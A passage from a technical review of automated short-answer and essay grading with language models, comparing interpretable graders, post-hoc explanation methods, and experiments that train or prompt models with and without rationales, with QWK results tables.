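Kim and colleagues designed AnalyticScore around four principles for graders in large exams. An explanation should be faithful to the computation that produced the mark. It should be grounded, so that the grader starts from elements a person can understand and point to in the student's work. It should be traceable, with every reasoning step a well-defined operation on known inputs. Finally, the steps should be interchangeable, meaning that a person could do any of them in the model's place.

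These principles rule out a lot of earlier work. In their view, a rationale that a language model writes on request fails the first principle. A grader that relies on a numerical similarity between two sentences is not grounded, since the number has no clear meaning in words. Maps of which words mattered most and figures for the model's confidence do not give an inspector steps to check or redo.

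AnalyticScore meets the principles only from the labels onwards. A language model picks each label by a process nobody can follow, and the grader discards the short explanation the model writes while choosing. However, a person can check the label against the answer. Kim and colleagues asked seven annotators, including two co-authors, to label 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of three subject areas. AnalyticScore's cheapest labeller agreed well with the majority of annotators, with a QWK of 0.90 in science, 0.72 in reading for information and 0.81 in literature. The middle label was much less reliable. In science, annotators used it for about 4% of pairs, while GPT-4.1-mini, another labeller, used it for about 13%.

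A faithful explanation can also be a poor justification. The statements come from students' answers, not the rubric, and the weights are set to predict the human marks. If strong students tend to mention bamboo, the bamboo statement could get a positive weight even if the rubric gives no marks for it. Test designers could at least find such a weight and remove it.

### What the calculation costs in accuracy

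Kim and colleagues report QWK for all ten ASAP-SAS questions. The table compares AnalyticScore, using GPT-4.1-mini as the labeller, with two score-only classifiers. The last column is Llama's QWK minus AnalyticScore's.

| Question | AnalyticScore | DeBERTa | Llama 3.1 8B, given the rubric | Gap to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (science) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 2 (science) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
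| 3 (reading for information) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 4 (reading for information) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 5 (biology) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 6 (biology) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 7 (literature) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 8 (literature) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 9 (reading for information) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 10 (science) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
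| Average | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

On the four science and biology questions that the King's group used, AnalyticScore averages 0.81 and DeBERTa 0.84. On question 6, AnalyticScore does much better than the thought trees, with 0.78 against 0.58. The thought trees also calculated the mark from yes-or-no judgements, but they applied the rubric's thresholds instead of learning from human marks.

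One comparison uses the same base model for both approaches. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a labeller on 10,000 examples labelled by a stronger model, o4-mini. With this labeller, AnalyticScore averaged 0.71. The same Llama model, fine-tuned as a classifier to output only a mark, averaged 0.76 without the rubric and 0.78 with it. Calculating the mark from visible labels therefore gave an average 0.05 to 0.07 lower. The choice of base model can't explain this gap, but the two versions learned from different data, which may account for some of it.

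Much of the loss seems to arise when the grader turns text into labels. With Llama not yet trained as a labeller, AnalyticScore averaged only 0.58. Kim and colleagues gave the same statements to NAM, an older method that looks for them by matching phrases and comparing sentence similarity, and it averaged 0.56. Across all these cases, the average ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 even though the statements were the same.

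Even with better labels, a weighted sum cannot make the value of one statement depend on another. Question 7 asks for a character trait and for evidence from the story, and evidence of kindness is worth little if the student has called the character selfish. AnalyticScore used 30 statements for this question, 15 for each part, but it could only add them up. A fixed list also gives no credit for a correct point that few students make. A longer list would help, but Kim and colleagues kept it short because a person can't follow a calculation with too many parts.

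The labels also take a lot of computation. Labelling one answer takes at least 45 model calls, three for each of the fifteen statements, and up to 105 if the labels keep disagreeing, whereas a classifier reads the answer once. Training the small Llama reduces the computation per call but not the number of calls.

*EssayCBM* (2025) describes a similar design for essays, a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a few human-readable concepts and calculates its output from them alone. The concepts are eight qualities of writing, such as the clarity of the thesis and the use of evidence. A teacher can change any of the eight scores and see the new grade at once. But a low score for thesis clarity is itself a judgement that needs a reason, whereas a reader can check in seconds whether an answer says that pythons are generalists. *REC-CBM* (2026), which proposes a concept bottleneck for open-ended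 answers, adds that earlier models of this kind did not account for measurement error, in the sense exam researchers use the term, in the concept scores.

### Starting from the rubric

In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues begin with the rubric instead of students' statements. One model fills in a form with the parts of the answer the rubric mentions, and a second gives the mark. For the question on stretchy plastics, the form has fields for whether the conclusion is valid and which improvements the student proposed. One student concluded that plastic B stretched most and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The first model recorded a valid conclusion and one improvement, the weight, and the second gave 2 points. A teacher who thinks naming the plastic also counts can see from the form why the answer didn't get 3.

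However, the second model also reads the original answer and may correct the form. The mark is therefore not a calculation from the stated judgements, and changing the form might not change the mark in the expected way. When the King's group tested this sort of freedom with GPT-4, it raised QWK only slightly.

The table compares the QWK of one-step scoring by a model with that of AutoSCORE. Wang and colleagues did not train any of the models for the task.

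| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science short answers | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Biology short answers | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| English short answers | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.58 |

QWK rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, and by 0.05 on average across all twelve. The form helped in every English and essay comparison, where the rubrics have several parts. Both Llama models got worse on biology, where the mark depends only on the number of key elements. Wang and colleagues suggest that this task was too simple to benefit and that errors in the form carried over into the marks. Two annotators checked the forms for a fifth of the answers. They found the number of key elements exactly right for 86% of the biology answers, and the number of design improvements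 exactly right for 72% of the science answers.

These gains are over weak baselines. The best result in the table, 0.74, is below what a trained classifier usually reaches on ASAP-SAS science questions. The method also takes longer to mark each answer, and Wang and colleagues had to write the form for each rubric by hand.

*RATAS* (Safilian, Beheshti and Elbourn, 2025) automates that step and keeps the final calculation fixed. GPT-4o splits each line of the rubric into a tree of simpler rules, stopping when it can't divide them further. It then judges whether the answer meets each of the simplest rules, and a program adds the results up through the tree. One line in the example rubric is worth 30% of the marks and asks students to explain how BERT is built and to describe one application. If GPT-4o split that line into two rules, each would be worth 15%, and an answer that met only the first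 would get 15%.

The program can share marks equally only if the rules matter about equally, so GPT-4o has to split the rubric into parts of similar importance. A bad split would distort every student's mark, but a teacher could spot it by reading the tree once.

Safilian and colleagues tested RATAS on 417 answers from university project courses, averaging 366 words. Its average error was 0.031, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.236 when GPT-4o gave a score directly. On answers longer than 600 words, the errors were 0.060 for RATAS and 0.277 for GPT-4o. The size of this improvement reflects the weak baseline as much as RATAS's tree. GPT-4o's direct scores had an R² of −0.63, which means that giving every answer the average mark would have produced smaller squared errors. Safilian and colleagues also did not explain how they chose the 417 answers from about 1,500, or compare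 RATAS with a trained score-only model.

### Explaining a score-only grader afterwards

An exam board that is satisfied with a score-only model can keep it unchanged and study its behaviour from outside. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, studied six DeBERTa graders this way, all of which they had trained for research. The graders marked pupils' writing on three tasks, with about 12,700 responses to each, and gave separate marks for expression and conventions. The graders' agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was between 0.78 and 0.89.

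Hemenway and Wolfe described each response with 61 measurable features, such as average sentence length, vocabulary and the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences. They then tried to predict DeBERTa's scores, not the human ones, from these features. If a simple model can reproduce DeBERTa's scores, the way it uses the features gives some evidence about what affects them.

| Stand-in model | Share of variation in DeBERTa's scores reproduced |
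|---|---|
| Six averages based on writing theory | 33–57% |
| Groups of features that vary together | 26–55% |
| Statistical factors | 43–86% |
| Random forest using all the features | 81–95% |

The random forest did best even though Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on new responses, which is harder than testing on the responses used to fit the model, as they did for the other three. But it is hard to follow because it averages 100 decision trees, each up to ten levels deep. The six theory-based averages would be easy to explain to a teacher, but they miss around half of what DeBERTa does. Keeping the score-only grader therefore preserves the accuracy of its marks, but there is still a trade-off in the explanation, because simpler explanations are less accurate.

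Even at 81%, the typical error for an individual pupil is √0.19, or about 0.44, of the standard deviation of DeBERTa's scores. If that standard deviation were 0.8 points, the forest would typically be off by about a third of a point, enough to change some marks after rounding.

Hemenway and Wolfe measured which features mattered using SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by measuring how the prediction changes when inputs are present or absent. For all six graders, the top feature was one that combined word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. For expression, features that Hemenway and Wolfe could link to the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the leading features' importance. For conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics, such features accounted for only 12% to 18%.

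This could mean that the graders that score conventions reward long, connected writing and give little weight to grammar. Alternatively, the 61 features may measure grammar too crudely, or one researcher's links between the features and the rubric may be incomplete. The study's results are consistent with all three explanations. An exam board would still want to know about the mismatch, which the high QWK didn't reveal, before using such a grader.

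This method describes a grader's general habits. In *ExASAG*, Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues (2023) instead explained single marks by pointing to sentences in the student's answer. They trained SciBERT, an encoder for scientific text, to pass or fail answers from a data mining course. They then used either SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token. Both methods give every token a value. The system adds these values up for each word, averages them over the words in each sentence (leaving out common words such as "the"), and ranks the sentences. It then shows the sentences that contributed most to the result, whether pass or fail.

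The classifier was trained on only 757 answers to 31 questions and had a macro F1 of 0.76. To test the explanations, Törnqvist and colleagues had annotators highlight the parts of 200 answers that justified the grade. They counted a match when at least half of the words chosen by either the system or the annotator were chosen by both. SHAP produced a match for 46% of answers and Integrated Gradients for 45%. The comparison somewhat favoured the system, because it selected as many sentences as the annotator had.

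A match shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. Törnqvist and colleagues warn that dropping common words and averaging by sentence may make the explanations more useful but less faithful. Highlighting also has trouble with omissions, because a student who loses a mark for leaving out the mechanism of exocytosis has written no sentence that the system could highlight as the reason. AnalyticScore can show the omission as a 0 beside the missing statement.

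### Auditing the words against the numbers

Most students and parents can't read a chart of SHAP values, so a developer may want a language model to put the explanation into sentences, but the model may invent part of it. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, tried to control this risk by checking every sentence. They were estimating how much taking advanced mathematics would raise each US high school student's chance of going to a four-year college, not grading work.

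A statistical model made each estimate, and a second method split it into a list of contributions. One student's estimate was 0.215. Starting from the average effect of 0.229, the method subtracted 0.046 because the student attended a private school and 0.041 because the student was already strong in mathematics, and added 0.038 because the family's socioeconomic status was below average, among other adjustments. The last item in the list was the part of the estimate that the method could not explain. A language model then turned each list into a paragraph, using only a fixed set of phrases to interpret the numbers. Pan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with about 2 billion active parameters, to produce the estimate, the list and the paragraph from the student's details alone.

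The automatic audit checks that the parts add up to the estimate, that the paragraph gives every cited factor with its value and contribution, and that every number in the paragraph appears in the list. For 1,834 new students, 98.8% of the small model's paragraphs passed.

The estimates themselves were much less accurate. They had a correlation of 0.71 with the original model's estimates and clustered closer to the average. The original model had advised 34 of the 1,834 students against the course. The small model recommended it to everyone, so it missed all 34 but agreed with the original model 98.1% of the time.

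Pan and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true effects, and trained the small model on either those effects or realistic estimates of them. About 26% of the factors it cited were irrelevant when it was trained on the estimates, compared with none when it was trained on the true effects. In both cases, the numbers matched the list in 99.8% of paragraphs, so the audit could not be used to distinguish a good source from a poor one.

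A similar audit would be easy to add to a grader. It could check that every quotation appears in the student's answer and that the credited elements add up to the mark under the rubric. It would have caught Llama 2's invented rubric for the protein synthesis question. It would not detect an error if the grader missed a correct element and then gave a mark consistent with that mistake. A grader whose marks cluster too close to the average could also pass every check while failing to give the top mark to the few students who earned it.

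## Training experiments that add or remove the rationale

Researchers can isolate the effect of a rationale by training one base model twice on the same examples, once with the rationale in the target text and once without it. In most of these experiments, adding rationales left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Accuracy fell mostly when models had to base an answer on reasons they had just written. Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, ratings of chatbot replies and similar tasks rather than from student work.

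### Two early experiments

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained models to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed. Crowd workers wrote explanations for about 570,000 such pairs. The researchers compared a model that output only a label with models that also explained it, and checked by hand about 100 explanations from each model that wrote them.

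| Output | Labels right | Explanations right |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 50% |
| Explanation, then label (with attention) | 81.7% | 64% |

Explaining after the label did not lower accuracy, but most of the explanations were wrong. One reason may be that Camburu and colleagues chose that model's settings for label accuracy alone. Putting the explanation first, and requiring the label to follow from it, lowered accuracy by a little over 2 percentage points. In this design, one network wrote the explanation and a second chose the label from it, without access to the original sentences. The second network was right 96.8% of the time when given human explanations, so most of its errors must have come from the explanations that the first network wrote.

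Some of the label-only accuracy may also have come from shortcuts. A model given only the second sentence of each pair still got 66 of 100 labels right, but it gave correct explanations for only about 7.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, found a way to train on rationales without making the label depend on them. They had PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, write rationales, and used these to train a T5 model with 220 million. A tag at the start of the input told T5 whether to output the label or the rationale. The loss was

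L = L_label + λ L_rationale,

where λ sets the weight of the rationale. The label has its own term, so a long rationale cannot dilute it as it can in a single output. The table compares the accuracy of this method with two alternatives on the same T5 model.

| Training target | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Harder sentence pairs (ANLI) | Common-sense questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
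| Label only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale and label in one output | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Label and rationale as separate tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

When the model was trained to write the rationale and then the label in one output, accuracy fell slightly on two of the four datasets. Training it to produce them as separate tasks beat label-only training on all four. The drawback for grading is that the model writes its rationale without seeing the label it gave, so it could give an answer 1 point and then explain why the answer deserved 2.

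### Rationales before or after the label

Later work has mostly confirmed that small models do better when the label comes before the rationale. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small decoders of up to about 2 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. A larger model, given the right answers, wrote the rationales. In some runs, the researchers shuffled the words of each rationale. The table shows accuracy averaged over all nine combinations of model and dataset.

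| Position of the rationale | Normal rationale | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | – |
| Before the label | 69.9% | 32.7% |
| After the label | 73.2% | 72.0% |

Rationales helped whether they came before or after the label, but the label-first version performed better in all nine combinations. The label-first gain must have come from training, because the model chose the label before writing the rationale. Shuffling the rationales reduced that gain only slightly. When the shuffled text came first, accuracy fell by more than half, because the model had to produce nonsense and then choose a label that fitted it.

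Do and colleagues compared both orders in RaDME, their essay grader, and also found an advantage in stating the mark before the rationale. In both studies, the teacher model had access to the right answer when it wrote the rationales, which may have favoured that order.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can also gain. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compares training on answers alone with training on answers and reasoning traces, for questions whose sources conflict. With the simplest prompt, traces raised answer quality by 12 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 for Qwen2.5 7B. The largest improvement was in the share of refusals that were justified, which rose by about 19 points for both models. The runs with traces used 3–6% more source examples, which is probably too few to explain gains of this size.

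### Training a model to rate conversations

Marking is more like rating a text's quality than like answering a multiple-choice question. In a 2025 experiment, Shah and colleagues used ratings of conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They used four different prompts to have three language models rate every conversation and explain their ratings. They averaged the twelve scores and had one of the three models merge the twelve explanations into one. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately for each dataset and quality, with and without the explanations. Adding the explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 comparisons.

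The researchers also tested each model on the five datasets it had not trained on, and on 500 conversations that human experts had rated. The table shows the mean squared error after one pass through the training data, averaged over the six models for each quality. Each cell gives the error without explanations, then with them.

| Quality rated | Same dataset | Other datasets | Expert-rated conversations |
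|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.0173 → 0.0147 | 0.0243 → 0.0187 | 0.0185 → 0.0145 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.0191 → 0.0147 | 0.0297 → 0.0210 | 0.0185 → 0.0156 |
| Staying on topic | 0.0200 → 0.0144 | 0.0304 → 0.0216 | 0.0216 → 0.0153 |

Explanations cut the error by about 22% on the dataset a model was trained on and 27% on the others. They increased it in only five of the 90 cross-dataset tests, such as when a model trained on question-and-answer conversations rated how well film dialogue stayed on topic. The practical gain is modest. The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, and if so, explanations reduce the typical error in rating naturalness on other datasets from about 0.62 to 0.55 points on the original 1–5 scale.

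The expert ratings are the best evidence, because everywhere else the "correct" score is an average of language models' ratings. Explanations lowered the error on the expert-rated set for every model and quality. But Shah and colleagues kept only conversations where two experts agreed on all three qualities. Examiners also have to mark answers they would disagree about, and explanations may help less with those.

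When the researchers cut the explanations to between 25 and 50 words, the models did about as well as with the full text. The explanations tended to open with an overall verdict, so the early words held much of the useful information.

### Replacing the explanations with other text

If explanations help only because longer targets slow down memorisation, any other text should help just as much. Shah and colleagues tested this on naturalness by replacing the explanations with random words. They drew the words from a dictionary, from all the explanations in the training data, or only from explanations with the same score.

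*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar test on a classifier that judges whether a prompt is safe and then gives a reason. The test replaced the real reasons with either one fixed sentence or reasons written for other prompts. The table shows how much of the improvement from real explanations remained with each replacement, and with the shuffled rationales that Wadhwa and colleagues placed after the label.

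| Text used in place of the explanation | Study | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentence | *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | None |
| Random dictionary words | Shah and colleagues | 21% |
| Another prompt's reason, any verdict | *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | 42% |
| Random words from all the explanations | Shah and colleagues | 45% |
| Random words from explanations with the same score | Shah and colleagues | 53% |
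| Another prompt's reason, same verdict | *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | 60% |
| The item's own rationale, shuffled | Wadhwa and colleagues | 86% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the tasks and measures differ, but they rise as the replacement text becomes more relevant to the item and its label. Extra length alone accounts for little of the gain. Vocabulary that suits the task seems to account for around half, and much of the rest comes from words about the particular item.

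Wadhwa and colleagues also tried keeping only the few words in each rationale that most affected the label, according to a gradient-based measure. Accuracy was 74.2%, at least as good as with full rationales. When they instead chose the words with Word2Vec, a general model of word similarity, there was no gain.

This suggests that when a grader is trained to give the mark before the rationale, the rationale helps partly by directing the model to relevant words in the answer. A rationale that mentions osmosis and active transport could teach the model to notice those words even if the rationale's sentences made no sense. More accurate marks after training on rationales are therefore weak evidence that the rationales are sound.

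The benefit of including reasons may also depend on the training method. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a model that learned verdicts alone did worse with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, than with full fine-tuning. Adding reasons closed that gap. Developers train many graders with LoRA or a similar method to save computing resources, so a comparison of training with and without reasons might not hold if the method changes.

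### Separate, joint and reasoning-grounded training

*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025) tested three ways of teaching a model to answer and explain. The tasks were artificial, and their right answers followed from known steps. In one, the model had to imitate a decision tree, which reaches a yes-or-no answer through up to seven comparisons. In another, a simpler tree decided whether to approve a mortgage based on details such as income and loan size.

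In separate training, one copy of the model learned to answer and another learned to explain. In joint training, one model learned both but produced the answer and the explanation independently. In reasoning-grounded training, the model first wrote a compact record of its intermediate decisions, such as "1,0,0,0,1", and then produced both the answer and the explanation from that record. The table shows averages over five base models, each trained on 2,000 inputs and tested on 200. An explanation counts as correct if it ends with the correct answer.

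| Training | Tree: answers right | Tree: explanations right | Tree: answer and explanation agree | Mortgage: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 53.2% | 98.0% | 53.6% | 83.0% |
| Joint | 48.4% | 98.5% | 47.7% | 84.0% |
| Reasoning-grounded | 80.3% | 80.2% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

Joint training did not improve the answers much. On a third task, multiplying and adding eight pairs of numbers, it lowered average accuracy from 70% to 53%. Learning to explain can therefore interfere with learning to answer, at least when the model has to answer in one step and there are few training examples.

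Reasoning before answering helped greatly because these tasks need several steps. Without it, answers on the larger tree were little better than guesses, although the same models reached the right result 98% of the time when they wrote out the steps in an explanation. Explanations became less accurate when they came from the compact record, probably because it was less thorough than a full explanation.

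Errors also accumulated as the record went on. Llama 3 8B got 99.5% of the first decisions in the record right, but only 74.5% of the last. When Cahlik and colleagues changed decisions in the record, nearly all the changes carried through to both the answer and the explanation. The record therefore determined the answer, which is not true of most written rationales.

Graders that record key elements before they mark, such as AutoSCORE, work in a similar way. But marking short science answers takes far fewer dependent steps than these trees do, so the gain in accuracy is probably much smaller.

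### Do accuracy and explanation quality rise together?

Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, measured both on the same models. Llama 2 13B wrote explanations for common-sense questions with five answer choices, and the researchers trained T5 models on them in four ways. The first was the separate-task method from *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. The second was counterfactual training, in which the model learns to answer correctly from the question alone but wrongly when the input includes a wrong explanation. The other two combined these methods, one using the original explanations and the other using versions that Llama had criticised and rewritten.

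In the human study, 117 people each rated 12 explanations on a five-point scale for plausibility, understandability, completeness, satisfaction and contrastiveness (whether the explanation shows why this answer is right and the others are not). The table shows differences from counterfactual training, the weakest method. The quality column is based on the average of the five ratings, which was about 4.04 for counterfactual training.

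| Training | Accuracy, 220M model | Accuracy, 770M model | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | +12.7 points | +6.2 points | +0.14 |
| Combined, original explanations | +7.9 points | +6.5 points | +0.11 |
| Combined, rewritten explanations | +10.3 points | +4.3 points | +0.28 |

Accuracy was only partly related to the quality of the explanations. Counterfactual training ranked last on both, but the method with the best-rated explanations was never the most accurate. With the larger model, rewriting the explanations raised their rating but lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that the longer rewritten text confused the models. The raters noticed clear differences only in completeness and contrastiveness.

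Every model in the study learned to explain, and Hendriks and colleagues did not train a label-only T5 for comparison, so this trade-off is between kinds of explanation. They also showed raters only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the ratings don't measure how convincing the explanations of wrong answers were. In grading, explanations of wrong marks matter most to a student who wants to appeal.

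### TRACT: written reasoning with a loss that respects distance

TRACT, the method that Chiang and colleagues developed, penalises large errors in the score more than small ones. It trains a model to write its reasoning and then a score from 1 to 5. The loss is

L = λ (Σ y · p(y | x, s) − y\*)² − log p(s, y\* | x).

Here x is the text to rate along with its rubric, s is the written reasoning and y\* is the correct score. The sum over the possible scores y gives the expected score, and the first term is the squared error of that expected score. The second term is the ordinary loss on the reasoning and the score. The researchers set λ to 1.

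Suppose the correct score is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. If the other 0.4 is on a score of 2, the expected score is 1.4 and the squared error is 0.16. If it is on 5, the expected score is 2.6 and the squared error is 2.56. The ordinary loss on the score is 0.51 in both cases. The ordinary loss is still useful, because a model that split its probability evenly between 1 and 5 would have no squared error when the correct score was 3.

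Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from reasoning that GPT-4 wrote, then writes its own reasoning for every training example. In the second, the researchers go back to the untrained base model and train it on this new reasoning, paired with the original correct scores.

The table shows Pearson's r for Mistral 7B, averaged over four sets of chatbot replies. Pearson's r is a measure of correlation, and 1 is perfect.

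| Reasoning used in training | Ordinary loss, likeliest score | TRACT's kind of loss, expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | 0.557 | 0.556 |
| The model's own | 0.521 | 0.650 |

Changing the loss and the way the model outputs its score raised the score-only version's result by 0.135, more than adding reasoning did in any comparison. Adding reasoning raised the result by 0.069 with the ordinary loss. With the new loss, it raised the result by 0.027 if the model had learned from its own reasoning and lowered it by 0.067 if the reasoning was GPT-4's. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score-only version rose from 0.567 to 0.642 with the new loss, while the full method reached 0.675.

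If only one of the two graders is trained with the better loss, a comparison could therefore show a large gap in either direction. If Chiang and colleagues had compared an ordinary reasoning model with a score-only model trained on the new loss, explaining would have appeared to lower performance by 0.066.

GPT-4's reasoning was harmful because the model learned to rely on it too much. On the training examples, the first-stage model had a typical error of 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's reasoning, but 0.63 when it used its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the training reasoning or newly written reasoning. When GPT-4 judged samples of its own reasoning and the model's, it rated its own slightly higher, at 4.78 out of 5 against 4.50. As in the study by Hendriks and colleagues, the better-rated explanations did not produce the more accurate model. A grader that gives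 its score before its reasoning avoids this problem.

Other ablations show that the method is delicate:

- **Ordinary loss in the second stage.** With the expected score still as the output, r fell from 0.650 to 0.617.
- **Starting the second stage from the first-stage model.** This lowered r to 0.515.
- **Training on the two losses in turn.** When the researchers finished with the squared error alone, the model often wrote broken reasoning or failed to reach a score.

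Reasoning also didn't improve results on the test set that most resembled the training data. The score-only model with the new loss scored 0.932 on that set, and TRACT scored 0.931. With the ordinary loss, adding GPT-4's reasoning lowered the result from 0.890 to 0.872. The gains came from the other three sets. An exam board that trains a grader on thousands of marked answers to one question and then uses it to mark more answers to that question might see little benefit from reasoning.

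The training scores came from GPT-4. Pearson's r does not measure how severely a grader marks. A grader that marked every answer one point too low would have an r of 1, but its QWK would be below 1.

### The missing experiment on student work

Few researchers have trained one base model on the same human-marked student work with and without rationales. RaDME did so in an ablation, where rationales raised agreement with human marks (QWK) by 0.047, but the mark-only version was unusually weak. In RLAES, marks were as accurate with a reward for feedback quality as without one, but both versions wrote feedback, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing feedback affects accuracy.

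In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) come close to the comparison needed. They compare training on human ratings alone with training on reasoning followed by the rating, on tasks that include rating student essays. To obtain the reasoning, they have a model rate each text several times and keep the first attempt whose rating matches the human one. They report that training with the reasoning significantly improved agreement with human raters across several datasets.

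This filtering excludes reasons that support the wrong rating, but it could also favour easier cases, because it drops any text for which none of the model's attempts match the human rating. Zhang and colleagues measure agreement mainly by how similarly the model and the humans rank the texts, so their results are hard to compare with the QWK figures for other graders.

*CARF* (2026) describes a system that decides which scientific papers belong in a review. A label-only version has the same base model, training articles, prompt and settings as the reasoning version, so the two differ only in the text each is trained to produce. Grading studies usually lack this kind of control.

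A grading experiment could do the same with the ASAP-SAS answers. It would need at least three versions of one decoder, trained to output the mark alone, the mark and then a rationale, or a rationale and then the mark. All three should use the same loss on the mark, but each should be tuned separately, since settings that suit an 80-word target may not suit a single digit. A fourth version, trained with rationales for other students' answers, would show how much of any gain came from the rationales' content. The experiment would need several training runs of each version to detect a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in QWK.

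The experiment would take little computing time. Chiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples in about 50 hours on one graphics card. The four ASAP-SAS questions that the King's group used have about 5,000 training answers in total, so at that rate each run would take two or three hours.

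## Prompting experiments that ask for reasons or only a score

Researchers can also test the effect of reasons without training a model, by giving it the same work under different instructions or settings. Asking a model to reason before marking essays lowered its agreement with human markers. When the work was short mathematical explanations, more hidden reasoning raised agreement slightly. Reasoning usually helps models choose the better of two answers, but written reasons often made models less accurate when they had to mark each answer separately, as exam boards require.

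### Reasoning effort and repeated marking

Many newer models generate a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can choose how much effort goes into it. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested whether more effort improves the marking of high school mathematics at Khan Academy, an online education provider. Students there select an answer to a question and then explain it to an AI assistant in up to four replies. A model judges whether the conversation meets each of two or three criteria. Frohn took 300 conversations on each of three questions, two in algebra and one in geometry. Three trained people judged every criterion, and Frohn tested the models against their 2,100 majority verdicts.

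The table shows each model's agreement with those verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which equals QWK when only two verdicts are possible. The figures in brackets are the cost of 1,000 verdicts at March 2026 prices.

| Model | No or minimal effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 ($0.27) | 0.700 ($0.36) | 0.743 ($0.43) | 0.742 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 ($0.95) | 0.705 ($1.15) | 0.752 ($1.47) | 0.763 ($1.85) |
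| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 ($3.22) | 0.760 ($3.95) | 0.759 ($4.79) | 0.763 ($6.12) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 ($0.67) | 0.710 ($0.65) | 0.782 ($2.81) | 0.771 ($1.91) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.794 ($3.88) | 0.788 ($4.11) | 0.793 ($4.13) |

Across the models as a group, accuracy rose significantly with reasoning effort, although no single step between levels was statistically significant. From the lowest to the highest setting, GPT-5.4 gained 0.062 and Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.058. The two smaller GPT models barely changed, and both did worse at low effort than with no hidden reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed best with the human verdicts, and extra effort made almost no difference to its performance.

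Effort settings are only a rough guide to how much a model reasons. In Frohn's cost test, Gemini 3 Flash used no reasoning tokens at low effort, an average of 716 at medium and 417 at high. GPT-5.4 made nearly all of its gain at low effort, where it used an average of only 42 reasoning tokens.

Each criterion needs its own request, so marking 1,000 conversations would cost about $9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort and 63 cents with GPT-5.4 Nano at no effort. Gemini's kappa is 0.044 higher.

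Frohn also tested self-consistency, in which a model marks the same work several times and the majority verdict counts. Using seven verdicts instead of one raised kappa by only 0.007 to 0.013 in the four models tested, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Seven verdicts from Nano would cost $1.89 per 1,000 criteria, about the same as one from Gemini 3 Flash at high effort, which agreed slightly better with the human verdicts.

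Taking a majority vote cancels random errors but not repeated ones, and these models nearly always gave the same verdict on the same work. If a model wrongly credits an answer nine times out of ten, the majority of seven verdicts will be wrong 99.7% of the time. Frohn cites a similar result from Xue and colleagues (2026), who had five other models mark short answers on longer scales. In their study, taking the majority of five marks from the same model improved QWK by less than 1%.

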